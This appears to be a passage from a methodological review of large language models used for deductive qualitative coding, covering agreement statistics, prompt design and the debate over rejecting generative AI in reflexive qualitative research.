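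On the other nine codes, zero-shot scored higher on five, few-shot scored higher on three, and they tied on one. Most of these differences are too small to mean much. For example, few-shot led by 0.86 to 0.82 on out-of-context references, but only about six of the 200 observations contained one, so a single observation could reverse the result.

The programming data are a sharper test of the need for context. Fourteen codes described what a student had changed between two attempts at a C# exercise. GPT-4 received only the changed lines, because whole programs often ran past 50 lines. It did well when the changed line contained the answer, reaching 0.80 for a new or edited comment and 0.93 for added lines. It reached only 0.10 on Function Body, which covers changes inside the main part of a function, while the humans reached 0.79. On Testing, which covers changes in the part of the program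 that tests the function, GPT-4 reached 0.54 and the humans 0.94.

The definitions are clear, and a programmer looking at the whole file would have little trouble applying them. But a new line that sets a variable to zero looks the same in either part of a program, so GPT-4 couldn't have known where the line belonged. These scores are therefore weak evidence about its ability to interpret code.

The programming results also make it harder to turn the tutoring results into a rule for choosing prompts. The few-shot prompt for the programming data paired a correct example with a similar-looking wrong one, because a single correct example had caused overgeneralising. Zero-shot prompting still did better on ten of the 14 codes and equally well on two. In the tutoring data, examples had greatly improved results for several codes that people found hard to agree on, but in the programming data they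 made results for such codes worse. Syntax Change, for instance, fell from 0.49 to 0.41.

In the published tables, 24 of the 34 codes across all three datasets reached 0.70 with at least one method, though the article's text gives 25.

### Do clarity and concreteness predict the result?

To find out what made a code suitable for GPT-4, Liu and colleagues asked eleven experienced qualitative researchers to rate the ten tutoring codes from 1 to 5. The researchers rated clarity (is the code well defined?), concreteness (is it tangible?), objectivity (can facts settle it?), granularity (does it concern fine detail?) and specificity (is it distinct from other codes?). They also rated how useful the examples were. The team then correlated the ratings with GPT-4's kappas using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the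 other.

| Rating | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Few-shot with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.50 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Concreteness | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Objectivity | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Granularity | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Specificity | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Usefulness of examples | – | 0.48 | −0.33 |

They suggest that clarity matters most when GPT-4 has only the definition, and that examples can convey a pattern that people find hard to put into words. Both ideas are plausible and fit the errors described above, but the correlations are very weak evidence for them. With ten codes, a correlation has to be about 0.65 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the strongest of these 17 is 0.55. The conference paper reports that none was significant, but the journal article discusses the same numbers without that warning.

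The correlation between clarity and performance is 0.50 for the zero-shot prompt, with a rough 95 percent interval from −0.19 to 0.86, and −0.24 for the few-shot prompt, with an interval from −0.76 to 0.46. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether clarity matters more for one prompt than for the other. In the published figures, clarity correlates almost equally with GPT-4's zero-shot kappas (0.50) and the human coders' kappas (0.48), although Liu and colleagues say that GPT-4's scores followed the clarity ratings more closely.

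Concreteness has somewhat better support. Clarification and Feedback, the two codes that never reached 0.70, also had the two lowest concreteness ratings, 2.73 and 2.82. If the ratings were unrelated to performance, the chance of this happening on any one scale would be 1 in 45. Across all five properties, the chance of at least one such match is up to 1 in 9, so the match is only suggestive. *Agreement Is Not Quality* reports a similar order across 72 codes, with codes for concrete task language at the top and codes for inferred intent at the bottom. It also credits Liu and colleagues with showing that such properties predict performance better than codebook size does, but they gave GPT-4 one code at a time and never varied codebook size.

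Another problem is that the team picked the winning prompt for each code using the same lines that supplied the published kappas, although they had refined the prompts' wording on separate lines. Taking the best of three scores this way tends to overstate the method's performance, especially on rare codes. The figures for Software are consistent with only 13 lines having that code, 10 of which GPT-4 found with the few-shot prompt. If it had found 9, kappa would have been 0.66 instead of 0.71, and the code would have missed the threshold.

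Picking the best prompt this way can't explain the larger gaps, such as the 0.31 between the top two prompts on Guided Practice. That gap is good evidence that the choice of prompt matters for that code, at least in these four sessions. To find out whether a code's properties can predict the best prompt, someone would have to choose prompts from the ratings and test them on new codes. Until then, trying several prompts on a labelled sample is safer than relying on the ratings.

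### Codes that people find hard

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has the most difficulty with the codes on which people also struggle to agree. If that is true, a team could measure its own agreement first and give GPT-4 only the codes its members agree on. The results in the tutoring table seem to contradict this conclusion. On Direct Instruction, people reached only 0.24, while GPT-4 reached 0.79 with examples. On Feedback, people did much better than GPT-4.

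The claim holds up much better when we separate the prompts. The figures below are Spearman correlations between the human kappas and GPT-4's. We calculated them from the published tables, leaving out Continuing Discussion, which had different prompts.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, 10 codes | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Minecraft, 9 codes | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Programming, 14 codes | 0.68 | 0.64 |

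When the prompt gave only a definition, the order of difficulty of the tutoring codes was almost exactly the same for GPT-4 as for the two human coders. The humans had also worked from the written definitions, so a vague definition would have made a code harder for all three. When the prompt included examples, this relationship disappeared in the tutoring data but not in the other two datasets.

This also helps to explain the result for Direct Instruction. The human coders' agreement of 0.24 was measured before they discussed their disagreements, while GPT-4's 0.79 measures its agreement with the labels they settled on afterwards. The examples and their short reasons probably conveyed some of the coders' shared interpretation to the model. The two people might have done just as well if they had started with the same examples, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 is the more reliable coder.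 But low initial agreement is a poor reason to give up on a code if the team can agree on an interpretation and illustrate it with examples.

High agreement between human coders doesn't guarantee that a model will code well either. Function Body and Testing are clear exceptions in the programming data, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, found a whole codebook of exceptions. Its 12 codes describe the questions that medical students asked a simulated patient. Trained coders had reached kappas of 0.95 to 1.00, but GPT-4o, working zero-shot on the Chinese transcripts, ranged from 0.11 to 0.75. It did best on routine background questions and small talk. One of its worst scores, 0.13, was for repeated questions, which a coder can recognise only by knowing the earlier conversation.

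Li and colleagues point to two other difficulties. Eight of the codes each made up less than 5 percent of the data, and GPT-4o reached 0.50 on only one of them. Many codes were also close in meaning. For example, "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" counts as a question based on reasoning about the disease, while "What triggered your chest pain today?" only specifies a symptom. When GPT-4o and a smaller version of it judged each code separately, they often mistook reasoning questions for symptom questions or routine ones. Overlap between codes can't fully explain the errors, because agreement was also modest on a second codebook with four well-separated categories.

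Human agreement also depends on who does the coding. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), Anglin, Milan and colleagues compare gratitude in Reddit posts with negative core beliefs, which are sweeping negative judgments about oneself, other people or the world. Identifying these beliefs takes more inference than identifying gratitude, but the human kappa was higher for beliefs (0.82) than for gratitude (0.75). A psychology graduate student and a faculty member coded the beliefs, while the Reddit annotators had no such expertise. Because the kappa between two people reflects their training as well as the difficulty of the code, it is an unreliable guide to how difficult a code will be for a model.

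### What changes with later models

Anglin and colleagues also provide a better test of whether prompts matter more for some codes than for others. They used GPT-5.4, a much later model, and Meta's Llama 3.3. For each code, they assembled 50 prompts from different wordings of the codebook, chose the best on one set of texts, compared further techniques on a second set and scored the final choice on a third. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1.

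On the second set of texts, the gap between GPT-5.4's worst and best zero-shot prompts was much larger for negative core beliefs (0.55 to 0.83) than for gratitude (0.77 to 0.87). A third code, for finding something positive in a bad experience, also requires inference but had the smallest gap (0.81 to 0.87), so codes that require inference aren't always sensitive to prompt wording. On the third set, the final prompts scored 0.92 for gratitude and 0.85 for each of the other two codes. Plain examples worked best for gratitude, and examples followed by explanations worked best for negative core beliefs, but the differences between the leading prompts were mostly not statistically significant.

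Missing context is still a problem for newer models. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (Shao, Feijóo-García and colleagues, 2026) studied 146 students who had used chatbots for a Python assignment. It used one codebook to describe each of the 662 messages students sent and another to describe how closely each student's final program followed the chatbot's code.

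GPT-5 did reasonably well on eight of the 12 message codes, which recorded what the student wanted, such as a complete solution or a fix for a particular error. On 91 messages that people had coded, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 and AC1 was 0.91, though alpha was as low as 0.21 for individual codes. The team used GPT-5 to apply these eight codes, and one of the original coders then checked every label and corrected any errors.

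The other four message codes recorded what the student had given the chatbot, such as the full assignment instructions or the code template. GPT-5's accuracy on these was so low that the researchers coded them by hand. This is surprising if success depends on how concrete a code is, because pasting in a document is a very concrete action, and human coders had reached an alpha of 0.98 across the codebook. Shao and colleagues don't explain the failure. GPT-5 may have had the chat but not the original assignment, and so couldn't determine whether a student had pasted all of it or only part.

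Shao and colleagues dropped GPT-5 for the codebook on program similarity because its agreement with human coders was too low to be useful. Agreement between the human coders was also weaker here, with an alpha of 0.43, although raw agreement was above 90 percent and AC1 was 0.87. About four in five students had copied the chatbot's code directly, which left few cases of anything else. Shao and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 struggled because the chatbot's code was scattered through a long conversation, and the coder had to compare all of it with the finished program. "Direct copy" is clearly defined as verbatim reuse of the chatbot's code, but no single passage contains the evidence for it.

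## The case that interpretation must stay with the researcher

Liu's team and Dunivin differ on which codes GPT-4 can handle, but both score it against labels that people had already agreed on. Many qualitative researchers reject that test for their own work, and some want to keep models out of that work entirely. Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argued for keeping them out in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, are two of the letter's five authors.

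Akinselure (2025), in *Scholars reject AI in qualitative research*, lists three grounds on which the signatories of an open letter reject generative AI. They argue that it only simulates intelligence and cannot make meaning, that qualitative research should remain a human practice, and that the technology does harm, especially to the environment and to workers in the Global South. They conclude that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases" of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. Their position therefore rules out even letting GPT-4o suggest a few first codes when the researcher does everything else by hand.

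### Two arguments about method

The first ground amounts to roughly this argument:

1. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning from what people said or wrote.
2. Making meaning requires an understanding of language and of the world it describes.
3. Generative AI predicts text from statistical patterns and has no such understanding.
4. Every phase of the analysis, including initial coding, involves making meaning.
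5. So generative AI has no proper place in any phase.

The second ground is about the person who does the work:

1. Reflexive analysis requires a researcher who has a position in the social world and examines how it shapes the analysis.
2. A model has no such position and so cannot examine it.
3. The tools used in a study should fit the values of its method.
4. So generative AI does not fit reflexive analysis.

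"Position" here includes ordinary facts about a researcher, such as their health or their job. A researcher who has pernicious anaemia might notice how often patients in the survey appeal to their own bodies as evidence, but might also be too quick to blame their doctors. A family doctor doing the same research might err the other way. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, treat this subjectivity as a resource and expect researchers to be open about it instead of trying to remove it. They call the fit between a study's parts "methodological congruence" and compare it to planning a dinner, where porridge would be out of place unless the host could explain why it was served.

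The second argument doesn't depend on the weaknesses of GPT-4 or any other model, because even a system that understood every word of an interview would never have been a patient or a doctor. The first argument is easier to challenge because it makes a claim about what models are like.

### What this means for codebook coding

The letter's title and abstract limit its rejection of generative AI to reflexive approaches. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reply in the same journal, treats the letter as a categorical rejection of generative AI in qualitative analysis and argues against it on that basis. The broader reading is partly excusable because the letter's second ground refers to qualitative research as a whole.

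The narrower reading fits the arguments much better. Reflexive thematic analysis needs a positioned researcher because its themes are that researcher's interpretations. Deductive coding with a fixed codebook, at least in the coding reliability approach, aims for labels that don't depend on who the coder is. Anyone who applies Dunivin's code for prizes and buildings named after Du Bois should mark the same passages, whatever they think of Du Bois. The second argument is therefore no reason to keep a model out of that task. The first isn't either, because a coder that reaches the agreed labels without understanding them has still done what the project needed.

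Framework analysis and template analysis are harder to classify, because they use codebooks without making coding accuracy the main test of quality. How far the letter's reasoning applies to them probably depends on how much interpretation a team does while coding.

The ethical ground has no such boundary. If energy use and the treatment of content moderators count against using a model on twenty interviews, they also count against using one on thousands of survey answers. But the signatories tie this ground to the other two. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, quotes them as warning against ignoring the harms "especially in light of points 1 and 2". Presumably they mean that harm is harder to justify when the tool can't do the job. A critic who answered the first two grounds would weaken the third, but would still need to show that the benefits outweighed the harms.

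### Why a high kappa would not answer the letter

Suppose GPT-4 coded the anaemia survey and reached a kappa of 0.90 with the researcher who wrote the code "I know my body". This would show that the model can reproduce one person's reading. A second researcher might have coded the same lines as fear of being disbelieved and produced an equally good analysis, yet the model's agreement with that researcher might be very low. Both figures would correctly measure agreement, but not the quality of the model's coding.

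Low scores don't support the signatories' argument either. GPT-4's weakest result in the Du Bois study shows that it applied a shared definition badly, but this is very little evidence about whether it could contribute to an analysis with no shared definitions.

Goh (2026) misses this point in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*. Goh, who runs a company that sells an AI platform for qualitative research, answers the letter partly with agreement figures. In one study, AI reached 96 percent agreement with experts on students' reasoning in 371 classroom transcripts. In another, it reached 92 percent on themes in 298 reports for United Nations agencies. Goh doesn't give chance-corrected figures, but even perfect agreement would only show success at a task that reflexive researchers aren't attempting. Some defenders of AI agree, including Nguyen-Trung and Friese,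 who call using such scores to vindicate AI in reflexive work "a textbook definition of methodological incongruence" (quoted in Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*).

Goh makes a better argument from the cases where the AI and the experts disagreed. In the classroom study, the system counted a student's personal anecdote as evidence. The researchers had dismissed the anecdote, and they then had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that a model doesn't need to be reflexive to provoke reflexivity in a researcher. This is a serious reply to the second argument, because it accepts that only the researcher has a position and still finds a use for the model. A colleague's objection can have the same effect, and few would say that it makes an analysis less reflexive.

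### Does it matter whether a model understands?

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, disputes the claim that models cannot make meaning. De Paoli, who has published several methods for thematic analysis with language models, complains that their critics often rely on "normative and speculative arguments" instead of evidence. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's answers from a person's. Following Turing, De Paoli asks whether a person working with a model can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. De Paoli thinks critics should judge the analysis itself, because nobody can observe understanding directly, even in other people.

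How well this argument works depends on what "cannot make meaning" means. It may be a prediction that a model's codes and themes will always be shallow. Nguyen and Welch make a very strong claim of this kind in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* (2026). In passages that De Paoli quotes, they argue that the limitations come from the basic design of current models, and that neither better prompts nor larger models can remove them. De Paoli replies that nobody has shown this, which seems right. Such a general claim is also risky, because a few deep analyses by a model would refute it.

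The signatories may instead mean that no understanding lies behind the output, however good it is. In that case, De Paoli's reply mostly fails to address their objection, because someone who sees analysis as an act of understanding won't be satisfied by a convincing substitute. De Paoli comes close to admitting this, writing that the two philosophical starting points can hardly be reconciled and that the proper object of study is the artificial system rather than the method, which is what concerns the signatories.

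De Paoli also traces the rejection to a Cartesian division between minds and machines. This may be a fair description of the first argument, but the second doesn't depend on that division. Someone who thinks the human mind is entirely physical can still believe that researchers, unlike chatbots, have a place in society.

### Who leads the analysis

Other replies accept much of what the signatories believe about models but deny that a ban on every use follows. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares their concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but thinks the debate should be about who has the epistemic authority to decide what the data mean. Greenhalgh separates AI-led analysis from human-led practices and thinks the ethical and environmental risks call for governance rather than a blanket refusal.

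In an AI-led version of the anaemia study, the researcher uploads all the answers, asks for six themes and tidies up their names. In a researcher-led version, the researcher first reads the answers and builds the "GP lottery" theme, about patients who worry that good care could end with a change of doctor. The researcher then asks the model for answers that don't fit, such as those from patients who trust that their treatment will continue, and rereads them before deciding whether to change the theme. The model may do a lot of work in both versions, but it works on an interpretation the researcher already has only in the second.

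Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend this kind of use, arguing that generative AI can be a legitimate support "under close researcher leadership and control", as earlier software for qualitative analysis has been. The comparison is only partly convincing, because traditional coding software stores the researcher's codes and retrieves the passages, while a language model can propose the codes itself.

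Nguyen-Trung and Friese go further in their own paper, which Glessmer summarises. They would have the model retrieve passages, summarise them and draw out contrasts, while the researcher explains what these mean and decides whether a candidate theme counts as a theme. They point out that researchers already "think with" books, diagrams and colleagues. They would also replace line-by-line coding with a conversation about the data, because they think people needed coding mainly to cope with limited memory.

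The signatories included initial coding in their rejection because, in reflexive analysis, deciding whether a line is worth a code is already an interpretation. Causal Map's *GenAI is distracted by shiny things*, which is separate from the letter, raises a similar objection to Friese's workflow, that a researcher who asks a model to identify themes at the start has already handed over a great deal of judgement. It also disputes the account of coding as a memory aid. Systematic methods developed partly to stop researchers from seizing on the first striking passage and ignoring uncomfortable ones, and a fluent summary could bring that problem back. Glessmer worries, more practically, that researchers short of time will accept whatever sounds plausible.

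These objections are strong against starting with the model's themes but much weaker against the search for exceptions to the "GP lottery", provided that the researcher has read all the answers first. A researcher who hasn't read them can't tell what the model left out, and so has less control than the word "led" suggests.

Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (2026), try to say what researcher control would require. They point out that generative AI includes a varied set of models, many of them open and able to run on a researcher's own computer. They ask researchers to practise "technological reflexivity", which means documenting prompts, looking critically at a model's biases, protecting participants' data, keeping control of the interpretation and validating results on held-out data. Used this way, a model can suggest rival readings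 and help find negative cases, those that contradict an interpretation.

Validation on held-out data fits awkwardly with a method that has no correct answers. It makes more sense if the researcher sets some interviews aside and later judges, without scoring, whether the interpretation still helps in understanding them.

Braun and Clarke's own account of congruence may be more permissive about such uses than the letter is. They allow researchers to be "*knowingly* incongruent" if they can explain their choice. A researcher who had read everything, used a model only to look for counterexamples and described how this changed the analysis would seem to have an explanation. The signatories could reply that some tools are never acceptable, but they would then need more than the general principle that methods and tools should fit.

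Their direct answers to critics have been brief. De Paoli cites an online post in which Deborah Lupton, another of the letter's authors, asked whether "AI Worship" was the new religion. Goh thinks the signatories are defending a professional identity based on slow manual work. Either suspicion could be true of some people, but neither affects whether the premises of the two arguments are true.

### What evidence could settle

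Evidence can settle whether a model's output lacks depth. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) reported that Microsoft's Copilot produced surface-level themes and many invented quotes. But De Paoli reran one of their five datasets with GPT-4o in smaller steps and found all 21 sampled quotes in the interviews. Jowsey, who also led the letter, acknowledged in the Copilot study that better prompting might help. However, better output would not answer the letter's second argument.

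Researchers could also test whether relying on a model makes people know their data less well. One group of analysts could receive suggested codes before reading a set of interviews, while another group read the interviews without them. Both groups could then answer questions about participants who contradicted the main pattern. If the first group remembered these participants just as well and developed equally varied themes, the worry about initial coding would matter much less in practice.

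Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, also advise against generative AI, but on the grounds that its risks outweigh its benefits. They object, for example, that the models are opaque. Better documented models and lower error rates should therefore make them at least somewhat less opposed.

No experiment could show whether an interpreter must have a social position. Someone who values jury trials because they give defendants the judgment of other citizens could accept that a machine predicts every verdict correctly and still refuse to let it replace a jury. Reflexive researchers can likewise hold that an account of people's lives should come from somebody who shares a social world with them and can answer for the account.

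*Reconfiguring Reflexivity in the Era of AI* (2026) considers the researcher's role in interpretation from both constructivist and posthumanist perspectives. Constructivists hold that people make meaning together, and that a model that speeds up the work may cut that process short. Posthumanists see agency as spread across people and their tools, so they have less reason to insist that every interpretation begin with a person. They still have to say who is accountable when an interpretation is wrong.

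## What instructions, examples and stated reasons add to agreement

Teams that apply a fixed codebook usually want a higher kappa, unlike reflexive researchers, and the easiest way to try for one is to rewrite the prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is to use precise verbs such as "classify", give the model a role, ask it to reason step by step on complex tasks, and include a few labelled examples. Most studies follow some of this advice, but few test it. Testing it means changing one feature of the prompt and keeping the rest the same, but researchers who need good labels tend to change several features at once and keep whatever works.

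*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) is one of the cleaner tests. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics and judged whether people used emotional language when a survey asked them to name the country's most important problem. The prompts covered all eight combinations of including or leaving out label descriptions, short clarifying notes and labelled examples. Adding any one of these to a bare list of labels brought most of the available gain in accuracy. Adding a second or third usually helped a little more but sometimes lowered accuracy.

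Bill titles and short survey answers are much simpler than most interview passages. Studies of harder material are less controlled, so it takes more work to tell which part of the prompt produced a gain.

### Names, definitions and rules

A model given only a code's name has to rely on the name's ordinary meaning. A definition can narrow that meaning, and a rule can settle a particular kind of case. In the policy codebook that Gunes and colleagues used, for example, bills about abortion belong under civil rights. In early trials the models often chose health, which is a reasonable guess without knowing the convention. The official description of the civil rights topic mentions abortion rights, but the team still added a separate note on how to handle these bills.

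Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, applied the same set of 21 topics to summaries of US Supreme Court cases. ChatGPT's kappa was 0.35 when the prompt listed only the topic names and 0.45 when it added short definitions. An earlier run that they also describe as unassisted had reached 0.46, which makes the improvement less certain.

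Many of ChatGPT's errors involved conventions that the human coders had followed. The coders filed tax cases under macroeconomics and most employment disputes in the entertainment industry under culture, while ChatGPT often chose government operations or domestic commerce for the tax cases and labor for the disputes. The longer description in the prompt by Gunes and colleagues lists tax enforcement under macroeconomics, so a fuller definition might have prevented some of the tax errors. But a musician's dispute with an employer would ordinarily count as a labor case, so a model would probably need an explicit rule to code it as culture.

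Definitions help with some codes but not others. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two other early models on four labelling tasks. Definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53 to 68 percent in identifying how headlines framed gun violence, and from 69 to 73 percent in detecting toxic comments. They made no difference in classifying whether one tweet supported, denied, questioned or commented on another. Definitions may matter most for words that people use in several ways, such as "toxic".

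A code's name can affect how the model applies it even when the prompt includes a definition. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Qualitative Methods in Health Services Research*, Chin-Purcell, Rosenberg-Carlson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 code interviews about services for people with substance use disorders. Some codes were broad headings, such as "Organization Characteristics", with narrower codes below them. GPT-4 used the broad codes too rarely until the team added "(Parent Code)" to their names. They don't report how much this changed agreement, but the result is consistent with Dunivin's experience with the misleading title "Academic Repute". Hila and Hauser likewise found that ChatGPT did much worse when they identified topics by number instead of by name.

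There is less evidence on exclusion rules. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025), in *Introducing HALC*, advise researchers to describe what a code covers and avoid describing what it doesn't, which also seemed to work for Dunivin. Some boundaries are hard to state that way, though. Hila and Hauser told ChatGPT to use "Law and Crime" only when no other topic explicitly applied, because it otherwise chose that topic too often. They didn't measure the effect of this rule by itself, and Nakamura and colleagues added exclusions to their codebook at the same time as several other improvements.

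Clarifying notes about how common a code should be need more caution. For the survey answers, Gunes and colleagues encouraged the model to match the proportion of emotional answers that experts would expect. This may well raise accuracy, but a team that wants to find out how common a code is can't steer the model toward an expected proportion.

### Nine codes for comments about security flaws

Camporese and colleagues used their staged prompts to test whether the steps that help human coders learn a codebook also help a model. They used 263 comments written by computer science students. The labels were unpublished, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Four people had each labelled about a quarter of the comments. For each person in turn, the team deleted that person's labels from the spreadsheet, had a model fill in the gaps for nine codes, and compared the result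 with the deleted labels. They did this with four models and four prompts.

| Prompt | What it added | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the study and the names of the codes | 0.37 |
| 2 | A definition and an example for each code | 0.42 |
| 3 | The other coders' labels on their own comments | 0.35 |
| 4 | Pairs of similar comments with opposite labels, and an explanation of each difference | 0.42 |

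The rise from 0.37 to 0.42 has a p-value of 0.037, which is above the 0.017 threshold the team used to correct for three comparisons, although they call the gain significant elsewhere. The second prompt added both definitions and examples, so either could have produced the gain.

The averages don't show that GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max changed in opposite directions with the third prompt, which included the other coders' labels. The published test statistics imply that GPT-5's kappa fell on all nine codes, while Qwen3-Max's rose on every code where it changed. With this prompt, GPT-5 marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method, whether or not it did.

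The recovery from 0.35 to 0.42 is statistically significant, but the test had also become easier. For the fourth prompt, the team used the comments people had disagreed on as examples and scored the models only on the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence that explaining hard cases helps.

These are the kappas with the fourth prompt:

| Code | Human coder with reviewer | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
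|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a variable or method | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions line numbers | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Mentions relevant keywords | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Relates to the specific vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Relates to security | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Mentions a potential exploit | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
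| Finds no vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Is unsure | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Is unclear | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Averaged over the codes, GPT-5 reached 0.26, Claude 0.30, DeepSeek 0.53 and Qwen 0.61. Scores varied far more between models than between prompts, so a team in this position would have gained more by switching models than from any of the prompt rewrites. All four models are newer than GPT-4o, so the low scores can't simply be a weakness of the GPT-4 generation.

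The way the team ran the models may explain some of the failures. They used ordinary chat interfaces and submitted whole spreadsheets, so a model had to fill in almost 600 cells at once. Claude responded with a broken web application until the team asked for lists instead. GPT-5 marked every use of "vulnerable" as a relevant keyword. A chat model can fill in a spreadsheet by writing a short program that searches for words, and such a program would make this kind of mistake, but the paper doesn't describe how the models filled in the cells. Dunivin's GPT-4 saw one passage at a time, and in the best runs it was given only one code at a time.

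The definitions were also very short, and some didn't match the way people used the codes. The codebook defines one code as mentioning line numbers, yet its example of a correct use is a comment that begins "In this line" and gives no number. Another code covers "relevant keywords" without listing any, and the codebook's example of a comment that lacks them is "I don't see any vulnerabilities." A careful person with only these definitions might make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. The small gain from the second prompt is therefore weak evidence of how much a full definition could add.

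The human figures set a very high standard, but two people coding the comments independently would probably have agreed less often. A reviewer checked labels that the first coder had already entered, and people tend to accept a label that looks reasonable. Still, this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.61 and the human average of 0.97.

### Labelled examples

An example can convey a distinction that a definition misses, but a model may follow the example's wording instead of the reason for its label, as GPT-4 did with the tutor's "All right, fellas". On average, examples seem to be about as useful as definitions. In the Supreme Court study, ChatGPT scored 0.46 with labelled cases and no definitions, and 0.45 with definitions and no cases.

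The number of examples may matter less than which ones the team chooses. Tang and colleagues, who scored interviews with mathematics teachers, tried prompts with three to seven examples. Kappa was 0.74 with three, five, six or seven examples and 0.55 with four. The test used just five transcripts with four scores each, so the gap comes from two of 20 judgments and is too small to be a reason to avoid using four examples.

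Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, replaced real examples with clearer invented ones. Their data were recordings of 14 groups of physics students discussing projects such as finding the best conditions for hitting a home run. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 judged whether each of 204 segments showed engineering design, physics concepts, mathematics or metacognitive thinking (reflecting on one's own ideas and progress). The original prompts typically had three student quotes that fit the theme and three that didn't. The team then asked GPT-4o to simplify each prompt and write typical, unambiguous examples.

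They also adjusted two settings that control the randomness of a model's word choice, and picked the better model for each theme. Together, these changes raised kappa by 0.14 on average. Kappa reached 0.70 for physics concepts and 0.60 for engineering design, but only 0.55 for metacognitive thinking.

Most of this gain can't be credited to the examples. For engineering design, the starting result came from GPT-4o with default settings and the final result from GPT-4.5. A separate comparison on that theme used GPT-4.5 throughout, and the polished prompt did noticeably better than the original, but polishing had changed the wording of the instructions as well as the examples. The team also chose the settings using the same segments that supplied the final scores, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to new data.

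Invented examples are still a sensible idea, because a writer can leave out the details irrelevant to the code that a real quote usually contains. But they may be too typical to help with the borderline passages on which coders disagree.

### Stated reasons

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If it quotes the relevant words and compares them with the definition before giving a label, the label can draw on that comparison. Reasons given after the label can't affect it, though researchers may still want them for checking. In Dunivin's study, having GPT-4 give reasons raised average kappa by about 0.09, but later results suggest that the benefit depends on the instructions the model is given.

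Tang and colleagues tested this combination in a study of their Smart Coder Framework. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, scored each teacher's transcript on four mathematical themes, using 0 for no evidence of the theme, 1 for partial or implicit evidence, and 2 for clear and well-developed evidence. Some prompts asked only for the scores. Others had the model find the relevant text, compare it with the theme's definition, and judge how strong the evidence was before scoring.

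The paper calls its revised prompts "instructed" and the original ones "uninstructed". These labels are misleading because the original prompts already contained examples and the team's first draft of the instructions. The team revised them by clarifying the distinctions between neighbouring scores and changing the examples to cover difficult cases.

| Instructions | Kappa, scores only | Kappa, reasons then scores | Transcripts with all four scores right |
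|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.43 | 0.36 | 17, then 16 of 60 |
| Revised | 0.49 | 0.60 | 20, then 28 of 60 |

Asking for reasons raised kappa by 0.11 with the revised instructions but lowered it by 0.07 with the first draft. A plausible explanation is that reasoning makes a model apply its criteria more thoroughly, which is useful only if the human coders used the same criteria. The team reports no significance tests, and the drop with the first draft reflected only one fewer fully correct transcript, so the loss is less convincing than the gain.

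Even that gain was uneven. Asking for reasons raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.39 on Quantity, which concerns whether a teacher understands a value in terms of its size, unit and what it refers to, but did not improve agreement on Covariance, which concerns how two quantities change together.

Hila and Hauser report a much larger effect from what they call step-by-step task decomposition. ChatGPT had to identify the people and institutions in a case, determine the main policy issue, consider the topics and then choose one. Kappa was 0.74 with these steps, compared with 0.45 with definitions alone.

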